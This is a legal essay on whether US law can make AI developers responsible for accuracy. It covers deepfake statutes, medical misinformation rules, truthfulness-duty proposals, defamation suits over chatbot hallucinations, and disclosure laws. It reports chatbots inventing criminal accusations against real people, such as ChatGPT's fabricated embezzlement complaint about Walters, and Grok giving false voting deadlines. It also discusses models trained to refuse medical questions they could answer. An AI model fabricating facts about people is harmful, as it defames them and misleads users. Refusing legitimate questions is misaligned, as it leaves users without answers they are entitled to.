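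Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary. But strict scrutiny also required the state to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez thought it had turned to censorship first. Defamation and privacy law already gave victims a remedy. The plaintiffs' expert also had evidence that X's crowd-sourced Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, were already checking facts on a large scale.

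Mendez also found viewpoint discrimination, because the law banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. He thought the law was too vague to obey as well. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might lose some votes and win others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law. The disclaimer would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that it would "kill the joke".

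AB 2839 was easier to defend than a general accuracy mandate would be. Whether Harris spoke certain words is a checkable fact, and the law applied only to people who knew the content was false or were reckless about it. A law that fined developers for every false answer about a candidate would also cover disputed claims about the candidate's record and punish honest mistakes.

The second law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to give users a way to report election deepfakes, respond to reports within 36 hours, and remove or label the deepfakes. X and the video site Rumble challenged it. Mendez ruled for them because the law conflicted with Section 230 by making platforms liable for failing to take down their users' posts. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) expressly leaves the First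 Amendment claims undecided.

A chatbot's developer probably could not use that defence, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. But one of Mendez's practical objections also applies to developers. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for the challengers, quotes him as saying that platforms cannot be expected to know what every politician has said. The law covered at least 866 candidates in 2026 and possibly hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide.

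California appealed only the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the challengers filed their brief in March 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If California wins, the challengers can revive their First Amendment claims against that law. The ruling against AB 2839 protects only three plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert. Anyone else California sued under AB 2839 could still cite Mendez's reasoning.

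### Minnesota's law and the trouble with suing early

Minnesota made election deepfakes a crime in 2023. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting begins. According to FindLaw, the penalty is up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for a first offence, rising to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to injure a candidate or influence the election.

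Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the refusal to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the court thought Kohls had no standing to sue, because Minnesota's law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and he had labeled his as parody. The same label had not protected him in California. In March, the plaintiffs asked the full court to reconsider, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, and no result appears to be public.

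Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, wrote an expert declaration supporting the law in this case. He drafted it with help from GPT-4o, and the declaration cited hallucinated articles. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider it.

X brought its own case, X Corp. v. Ellison, in 2025. That December, Judge Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it was likely to break the law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, X described itself as playing a "backseat role" and gave no evidence that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election. X amended its complaint and continued with its First Amendment claim. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss the amended complaint too, arguing that X faces no credible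 threat of prosecution.

| Law | Whom it restricts | What decided the main ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who distribute election deepfakes | First Amendment and vagueness | Blocked for three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that host them | Section 230 | Blocked for X and Rumble; appeal pending |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | People who distribute them to affect an election | Standing | In force; X's challenge continues |

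No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. Its intent requirement makes it narrower than California's, but it still punishes political speech for being false. In a newer case, a federal court did reach the constitutional question about Montana's law. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking it.

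AI developers would find it easier than X did to challenge a truthfulness mandate early. X could not show that it meant to influence elections, but a mandate with no intent requirement would apply to every AI developer, because all of their models make mistakes.

### AB 2098 and the "scientific consensus"

California's medical misinformation law, AB 2098, in force from January 2023, made it "unprofessional conduct" for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about COVID-19 as treatment or advice. It did not apply to doctors' posts on social media. The state already licensed doctors and could discipline them for bad care, so it had more authority over them than it has over an AI company.

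The definition of misinformation was difficult to apply. It covered false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care", but nobody had said how doctors were to identify the consensus or how many experts had to share it. Consensus can also change quickly. In early 2020, US health officials told the public not to wear masks, then reversed that advice in April.

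Federal judges disagreed about the law. In December 2022 Judge Fred Slaughter refused to block it, seeing it as a regulation of medical treatment that burdened speech only incidentally (California Corporate & Securities Law, *Federal Judge Enjoins Physician Gag Law*, 2023). Mark McDonald, one of the doctors in that case, had complained that the medical board interviewed him about alleged misinformation even though none of his patients had objected (*Mark McDonald et al. v. Kristina D. Lawson et al*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2022).

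A month later, in *Hoeg v. Newsom* (2023), Judge William Shubb blocked the law for the doctors and organisations suing in his court. He thought the term "scientific consensus" was too unclear for doctors to tell what the law forbade, so he did not need to decide the free-speech claim. KFF Health News' *California's Covid Misinformation Law Is Entangled in Lawsuits, Conflicting Rulings* reports that the state chose not to appeal, hoping to win in the cases where judges had not blocked the law. The legislature then repealed AB 2098, effective January 2024, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the rest of the dispute as moot.

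So no appeals court decided whether a state may discipline doctors for contradicting a consensus. But Shubb's objection would apply to any rule that required developers to train medical models to match the consensus, because developers could not know which guidelines the state would later count as part of it.

### What Chiles v. Salazar leaves to the states

The Supreme Court has since made laws like AB 2098 harder to defend. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to try to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of clients under 18, a practice known as "conversion therapy". Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, argued that the ban violated her right to free speech, but a federal appeals court treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct.

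On 31 March 2026 the Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found that the ban discriminated against Chiles for the views she expresses in therapy. It allowed a counsellor to help a teenager accept being gay but not to help the same teenager try to change. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that such discrimination triggers strict scrutiny. The appeals court must now apply this stricter test to the ban, which the Court did not itself strike down.

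In a concurrence joined by fellow liberal Justice Sonia Sotomayor, Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the law "regulates speech based on viewpoint", according to Reason's *Why SCOTUS Ruled 8–1 Against Colorado's 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* (2026). But according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*, she added that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question".

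Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, thought Colorado was regulating treatment that happened to consist of words. She warned that the ruling "opens a dangerous can of worms" for states that regulate medicine. Bard (2026), a professor of law and of medicine, likewise argues in *Chiles v. Salazar* that the ruling threatens states' ability to protect children. Their concern is serious because a licensing board can act before many patients are harmed, while a malpractice suit requires an injury.

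States keep a good deal of power, however. In National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018), the Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but it allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, giving malpractice law as an example. A state can therefore punish a doctor who injures a patient with incompetent advice, require doctors to get patients' informed consent, or prosecute someone who sells a fake cure.

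AB 2098 would probably now face strict scrutiny, since it let doctors repeat the consensus to patients but punished them for departing from it. A law requiring chatbots to give the state's view of vaccine safety would also favor one side of a debate. A rule requiring reasonable care in calculating doses would not, because dosing errors do not express a side, but it would still raise Kagan's more difficult question.

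### Whether a chatbot can have a professional's duties

A surgeon's conversation with a patient accompanies an operation, so a state can regulate the operation and affect the conversation only incidentally. A chatbot, like Chiles, produces only words, which makes it harder for a state to argue that an accuracy rule for medical chatbots regulates treatment.

Courts would also have to decide when a chatbot's answer counts as professional advice. Justice Byron White suggested a test in Lowe v. SEC (1985), a case about an unregistered investment adviser who published newsletters. White thought that people practise a profession when they take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment for that client's circumstances, but not when they publish general advice. By that test, a chatbot that lists the side effects of ibuprofen is publishing, while one that reads a user's blood tests and recommends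 a different dose of a heart drug looks much more like it is practising medicine.

Even individual advice can receive strong protection. Ron Hines, a retired Texas vet, advised pet owners around the world by email, but Texas law required him to examine the animal first. In Hines v. Pardue (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment because it regulated what he said. A year later, in Upsolve v. James, a different appeals court was more sympathetic to New York's rule that only lawyers may give legal advice, treating it as content-neutral and applying intermediate scrutiny. A state could rely on Upsolve to defend a requirement that a licensed professional supervise a chatbot that diagnoses patients, but Hines would make that requirement harder to defend in Texas.

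State laws have so far mostly avoided setting a standard of accuracy:

| Law | What it does | Does it measure accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Forbids companies to offer AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; fines of up to $10,000 | No |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Forbids AI providers to claim that their system can provide professional mental health care | No |
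| California AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | Forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | No |

California's approach is the safest constitutionally. It is easy to check whether a chatbot called itself a doctor, and the lie resembles the impersonation offences that all nine justices accepted in Alvarez. Illinois goes further and bans a whole kind of conversation, including good advice. The ban applies whatever view the chatbot takes, so it does not directly conflict with Chiles, but a company could argue that the state is suppressing speech when a narrower rule would be enough. S7263, a bill introduced in New York in 2025, would make companies liable when a chatbot gives advice that only a licensed professional may give. Like the Illinois law, it would apply even when the advice is correct.

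If a court did apply a professional standard to a chatbot, it would require reasonable care, not correct answers. A doctor who examines a patient properly and still makes the wrong diagnosis is not negligent. Similarly, a developer would have to test the model on common medical questions before release, watch for dangerous errors and fix those that users report. After hearing from experts, a jury could decide whether the developer had done this, without any official listing the correct answers in advance. The standard would be fairest when applied to a company that sells its chatbot as a medical adviser, because that company has chosen the role. A general-purpose chatbot that answers an occasional question about aspirin has a much weaker connection to the profession.

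### Two proposals for a general duty of truthfulness

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a legal duty for developers in Europe that would not be limited to a single field. They are concerned about "careless speech", their term for confident, plausible answers from a model that contain mistakes, misleading references or bias. One such answer may do little damage, but they argue that millions will gradually degrade science, education and people's shared sense of what is true.

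They reviewed EU law, including the AI Act and product liability rules, and found only limited duties to tell the truth in particular sectors. They propose requiring developers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. This has an advantage over leaving the job to a company, because the public cannot see or vote on the instructions a developer gives its raters.

Careless speech would be hard to regulate in the United States for the same reason it is worrying, which is that it often involves no identifiable falsehood or identifiable harm. Fraud and defamation require both. Wachter and her co-authors draw on a German case in which Google was liable for autocomplete suggestions, but those suggestions had linked a particular man to fraud, and he was the plaintiff. His case supports a narrower duty than the one they propose. An oversimplified answer about the causes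 of inflation has no such victim, and a regulator who called it careless would be taking part in an economic argument.

Democratic participation would not solve this. In West Virginia v. Barnette (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that a school board could not make children salute the flag, and explained that fundamental rights do not depend on the outcome of elections. A citizens' panel could advise developers, but if the law made its conclusions binding, a majority would decide which factual claims a model could make, and people with unpopular views would be most likely to lose.

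In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They suggest that dedicated bodies test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. They think it can be reasonable to hold machines to a stricter standard than people, partly because one system may speak to many users.

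Their standard is more practical than a general duty of truth because it tolerates errors that no developer could have prevented and allows answers that express uncertainty. But somebody still has to decide how much risk of falsehood is acceptable. If a regulator allowed only a 5% chance of error, a model would have to withhold an answer with a 90% chance of being right, which would be absurd for a question about a film title.

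Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. The CDC's 2025 change to its website on vaccines and autism illustrates the risk, because any evaluator required to follow the agency would have had to start marking accurate answers wrong.

| Part of the proposals | Likely result in the United States, if answers are protected speech |
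|---|---|
| Binding duty to be truthful on every subject | Fails strict scrutiny |
| Penalties for oversimplified or slanted answers | Fails, and is probably too vague as well |
| Public panels whose conclusions bind developers | Fails |
| Government approval of a model's truthfulness before release | Almost certainly fails as a prior restraint |
| Liability for negligent falsehoods that injure somebody | Could survive in a narrow field |
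| Voluntary standards and private certification | Lawful, because government compels nothing |

The last row covers more of *Truthful AI* than it might seem, because *Truthful AI* does not insist on legislation. An industry body could test models and publish the results without raising any First Amendment issue. The duty in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's article depends much more on legal force.

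### A narrow duty on polling dates and drug doses

A legislature could keep only the fifth row. Mendez similarly suggested that California limit AB 2839 to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures".

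Polling dates are unusually suitable because state law sets them. When an official says that a primary is on 2 June, nobody has to trust her judgment on a disputed question. A wrong date can also keep someone from voting.

Mansky concerns intent to mislead, though, and a developer whose chatbot gives the wrong date has usually made a mistake. In August 2024, five secretaries of state wrote to Musk to complain that Grok had wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. X then changed Grok to send people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. A court applying strict scrutiny would ask why a state needed penalties when a letter had worked. The state could answer that the false information had already circulated for more than a week, and that another company might ignore such a letter.

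Errors in drug doses do more damage, but the correct dose is less settled than it looks. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. A chatbot that recommends a daily dose for arthritis is plainly wrong. The maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult is less clear. US regulators allow 4,000 milligrams, while the maker of Extra Strength Tylenol recommends no more than 3,000 unless a doctor advises otherwise. Doctors also lawfully prescribe many drugs in ways that regulators have not approved. A sensible rule would therefore forbid clearly dangerous answers and allow the range of reasonable ones.

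A statute with a good chance in court would combine several limits:

- it would cover a short list of facts written into the statute, such as voting dates and lethal dosing errors
- it would apply only when the user was asking for real information, not writing a novel
- the developer must have failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring reports of the error
- somebody must have relied on the answer and been harmed, by losing a vote or suffering an injury
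- the developer could always comply by declining to answer or by sending the user to a reliable source.

With these limits, the law would resemble ordinary negligence law, which has always allowed some liability for words. A state could argue that it was compensating injured people and leaving others to determine what is true. It could also ask for intermediate scrutiny under Breyer's opinion in Alvarez, but it should prepare for strict scrutiny, which the voting rule would probably survive. The dosing rule is less certain to survive because courts have protected publishers of mistaken information, as in the mushroom encyclopedia case. That rule would be safest if it covered only answers tailored to a particular patient.

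A model's refusal to answer can do more harm when the question is medical than when it is about voting. A voter who gets a link instead of a date loses a few seconds, but a parent asking at night how much medicine to give a feverish child may not be able to find a doctor. A developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to refuse such questions even when it could answer correctly. The legislature could reduce that risk by protecting developers whose models repeat the dose on the drug's approved label.

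It would also have to keep the list short. A list that began with polling dates could soon include election fraud or vaccine safety, a danger Kennedy warned of in Alvarez. Requiring proof of individual harm would make such additions less useful to politicians, and keeping the list in the statute would at least force legislators to vote on each one.

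## Walters v. OpenAI: liability for false statements about people

Defamation law already has most of the limits that would make a narrow duty on drug doses defensible. A person who sues must identify a particular false statement that harmed their reputation, and the court hears evidence about that statement alone. Under Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps (1986), a plaintiff suing a media company over a matter of public concern must also prove the statement false. The prospect of paying damages could therefore push developers toward accuracy without the government writing a list of correct answers. Walters v. OpenAI, the first American defamation suit against an AI developer, ended in a complete victory for OpenAI.

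### The invented embezzlement

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, editor of the gun-news website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts the exchange. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. After two more attempts, it summarised a nonexistent case in which the foundation's founder was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer and chief financial officer. ChatGPT also supplied the text of a complaint. Walters had never held either job, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

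Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the story. The ABA Journal reports that he found it was false within about 90 minutes and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI the next month. Georgia trial judge Tracie Cason let the case go forward in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence.

### Why Walters lost

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's finding that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things and had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. He had also just read that ChatGPT could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. Cason added that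 the output could not defame Walters because Riehl did not believe it.

The messages about the link and the cutoff date are good reasons to doubt that answer. The general warnings are a weaker reason, because they accompany true and false answers alike. Goldman observes that if such warnings were enough to defeat liability, these lawsuits would be pointless. Eugene Volokh had argued in "Large Libel Models?" (2023), an early and influential article on AI and defamation, that general warnings should not defeat liability. A newspaper can't escape liability by announcing that its stories may contain mistakes, and AI companies promote their models as useful sources of information.

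Cason also ruled for OpenAI on fault. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) and later cases, the Supreme Court set the minimum fault that the First Amendment requires.

| Who is suing | Fault needed to recover proven losses | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private person, on a matter of public concern | At least negligence | Actual malice |
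| Private person, on a purely private matter | Usually negligence, under state law | Less than actual malice can be enough |

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. "Actual malice" means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and it has little to do with spite. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement's truth, not just carelessness. Presumed damages are money a jury may award without proof of a loss.

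Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it hallucinated. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut him. Another plaintiff could hire an expert to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

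Cason classified Walters as a public figure, partly because his radio programme had an audience of about 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. Walters therefore also had to prove actual malice. His lawyers objected in their *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that he was known only for gun rights and that there was no public controversy about embezzlement before ChatGPT's false output. They had a point, because some people count as public figures only on the subjects where they have sought attention, and a model can generate a false accusation on any subject.

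Walters's lawyers then argued that OpenAI's warnings counted against it. They compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". But Judge Cason required evidence about the particular answer Riehl received, and nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that it would probably be false.

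Walters also had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked for a retraction, which he had to do before seeking punitive damages. Judge Cason's decision does not bind other courts, and a plaintiff whose customers or neighbours believed the falsehood would have a much stronger case.

### Customers who believed the answer

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it has such evidence. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued Wolf River. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and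 sued Google in March 2025.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive told him the claims were false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Volokh considers the case much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with tangible losses. If so, it needs to prove only negligence to recover them.

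Wolf River also says that Google's summary cited several web pages, none of which mentioned such a lawsuit. The citations would make a reasonable reader more likely to believe the claim. Software could check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, which is the kind of precaution Walters failed to identify. Volokh's 2023 article suggested a similar check for quotations. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No decision on the merits, including whether Google was negligent, appears to be public.

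In May 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims about two companies in AI Overviews. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, Connor reports for the broadcaster DW, but the judges found that nothing in the summary indicated it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal. American judges apply different fault rules, but they will also have to decide whether readers should know that AI output may be unreliable.

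### Whether ignoring a notice is enough

The law does not attribute intent to machines, so a plaintiff has to prove that a person was at fault. A public figure suing a newspaper for defamation, for example, must show that someone responsible for publishing the story acted with actual malice. At an AI company, the person most likely to be at fault in this way is someone who read a complaint about an earlier answer.

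Volokh's article proposed that liability could begin after that complaint. A newspaper that refuses to retract a story may not have doubted it when it printed it. But a chatbot publishes a claim again each time it repeats it to another user, so a developer that receives proof that the claim is false and does nothing could be knowingly publishing a falsehood the next time the chatbot repeats it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is testing this theory against Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented sexual assault accusations and an invented shooting conviction. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

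In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Both sides accepted, for that stage, that Starbuck was a public figure. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could stop them. She did not rule out that Google's lawyers were among those responsible for policing its AI. She declined to follow *Walters* because Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, and because the court did not yet have evidence of which warnings users saw.

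The ruling is less damaging to Google than it sounds, because at this stage Delaware judges ask only whether a claim could succeed, and Adams had not seen the letters. If the letters were about one false accusation, Google would not necessarily have known that its model would generate a different one. Under Cason's approach, Starbuck would need evidence about each answer he sued over.

Starbuck also relies on outputs from Google's AI, which he calls admissions, stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory of actual malice. Adams let Starbuck use the outputs for now, but they are poor evidence because a chatbot doesn't ordinarily have access to records of other users' conversations or to its developer's motives, and leading questions can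 easily produce a false admission. Internal emails or training records would be much more persuasive.

James Keene's lawsuit against Google is a clearer test of notice because he alleges that the same falsehood kept reappearing. Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that AI Overviews falsely described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September. According to his amended complaint of 14 October, the false claim appeared again in June 2026, long after he had told Google it was wrong. Google had not yet responded, and Keene has not proved his allegations.

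Telling a developer that its model made a false statement about someone should not automatically establish actual malice, because guilty people also deny accusations. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court said that publishers need not believe every denial, but it also held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. A post saying "your chatbot lies about me" is therefore weak evidence of actual malice. A letter that quotes the false answer and encloses court records disproving it is much stronger evidence, especially if the developer could have easily blocked the claim and didn't.

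### What developers would do to avoid liability

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about whether particular officials have faced criminal charges, and 50 are false. If the law made the developer pay for every false answer, its cheapest option might be to refuse all such questions, and users would lose the 950 true answers. Now suppose that checking answers against court records would catch 40 of the 50 errors at a reasonable cost. Under a negligence rule, the developer could owe damages for those 40 if it skipped the check. If it ran the check, it would owe nothing for the remaining ten, so it could keep answering.

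Losing the 950 true answers is an example of what courts call a chilling effect, the silencing of honest speakers that worried Justice Breyer in Alvarez. In Gertz, the Supreme Court warned that making publishers guarantee every fact could lead to "intolerable self-censorship". It required fault so that careful publishers could make some mistakes without owing damages.

Name filters are an alternative, and ChatGPT has already used one. In late 2024, users found that it stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Blocking his name prevented the false accusation, but it also prevented ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower. A name filter also affects everyone else with the same name.

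Even a lawsuit that fails can encourage such filters, because defending it is expensive. Some federal courts try to dismiss weak defamation cases early for this reason, but Adams found no such special rule in Delaware. Developers might respond by blocking output about the people most likely to sue, who will often be public figures users have good reason to ask about.

AEI praises the Walters ruling for encouraging companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. But displaying a warning costs almost nothing, so if courts treated it as a complete defence, developers would have less legal reason to pay for factuality training. Courts would do more for accuracy if they gave more weight to precautions against errors than to warnings.

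Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue in "Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?" (2023) that AI should not be categorically immune, but that liability will depend heavily on technical details. Section 230, for example, is more likely to protect a tool that extracts passages from websites than one that composes its own claims. This could reward a developer for copying a false passage word for word instead of checking it. Henderson and his co-authors therefore urge courts to consider which designs their rulings encourage.

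Settlements can influence training too. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing political bias and hallucinations. Because the agreement is private, the First Amendment does not restrict it. But Meta could correct false claims about Starbuck without his views on how a chatbot should discuss politics, and a court could not have awarded him an advisory role as compensation.

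### Whether a court could order retraining

A victim may care more about stopping a falsehood than about winning damages. Courts traditionally left libel victims to seek damages and refused to order the speaker to stop, because an order that forbids future speech is a prior restraint. Many now allow a narrow order after a trial. In Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen (2007), California's Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid a woman to repeat statements about a bar once a court had found them defamatory. In Kinney v. Barnes (2014), the Texas Supreme Court allowed orders to delete defamatory posts but not orders against repeating them, because a false statement may later become true or may be lawful in another context. The US Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

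The Texas distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because it generates each answer anew. There is no post to delete, so any useful order would restrict the chatbot's future output.

| Court order | Likely result, if answers are protected speech |
|---|---|
| Filter a claim before any trial on whether it is false | Almost certainly an unlawful prior restraint |
| Stop repeating a specific claim that a court has found false | Lawful in many states; doubtful in Texas |
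| Stop mentioning the plaintiff | Too broad, because it suppresses true statements |
| Retrain the model to stop repeating one proven falsehood | Possible in principle, but a filter would usually be less restrictive |
| Retrain the model to be accurate about people generally | Almost certainly too broad |

Even the narrow order in the second row would be difficult to write. A filter based on exact words would miss paraphrases, while one based on meaning would sometimes block corrections, such as "ChatGPT falsely accused Walters of embezzlement". The court would also have to let the developer ask it to modify the order if the facts changed.

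Retraining a model to remove one claim can change its answers on other subjects, and it cannot guarantee that the claim will never reappear. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that the Munich order carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. An American developer facing similar penalties would have good reason to block the plaintiff's name altogether, even if the judge had ordered something narrower.

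A judgment for damages avoids most of these problems and can still lead the developer to change the model. Once a court has found a claim false, the developer has clear notice and can add a filter, improve retrieval or retrain the model. If it does nothing and the model repeats the claim, the next plaintiff will find it much easier to prove actual malice.

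## California's disclosure laws: what developers can be made to say about accuracy

A state can require AI developers to publish facts about how a model works or how often it errs, without deciding what the model should say. Such a requirement can apply before a false answer hurts anyone, whereas a defamation judgment comes only afterward. California has passed several disclosure laws for technology companies, and Elon Musk's companies have challenged two of them. X Corp. defeated much of a law on how social media platforms handle misinformation. xAI has so far failed to block a law on AI training data.

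The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so making a company state something factual burdens its speech even if the statement is true. This applies to a notice on a developer's website whether or not a chatbot's answers are speech, because the notice is the developer's own statement.

### Three tests for compelled statements

The lenient *Zauderer* standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he did not mention that they might still have to pay court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact about his own service.

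Other commercial speech falls under Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission (1980), in which the Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Under this form of intermediate scrutiny, the government must have a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. Strict scrutiny applies to required statements that aren't commercial, such as a company's position on a political dispute.

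Judges disagree about which disclosures *Zauderer* covers. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), some courts apply it to a wide range of factual disclosures about products, including the country meat comes from. Under a minority view, it covers only disclosures that correct misleading advertisements like Zauderer's.

A true statement can still fall outside the lenient test. In National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC (2015), the conflict minerals case, a company that couldn't trace its minerals could truthfully say that its product had not been found "DRC conflict free". But the appeals court thought the phrase implied that the company was to blame for a distant war, and an earlier ruling in the case had compared the statement to confessing "blood on its hands". Companies could add an explanation in their own words, but the court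 did not think that was enough to save the rule. The court left in place the companies' duty to investigate their suppliers and report what they found.

The Supreme Court set further limits in National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra (2018), a case about centres that try to dissuade pregnant women from having abortions. California required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence, a plain fact about themselves. The Court rejected that requirement too, because California had no real evidence that women were confused and because the requirement was too burdensome. For example,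 a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

### X Corp. v. Bonta and reports on misinformation

California's AB 587, signed in September 2022, applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, each company had to tell the state's attorney general whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and three other categories of content, and provide any definitions. It also had to describe its policies and report how many posts it had flagged or acted against in each category. A company that omitted something important faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

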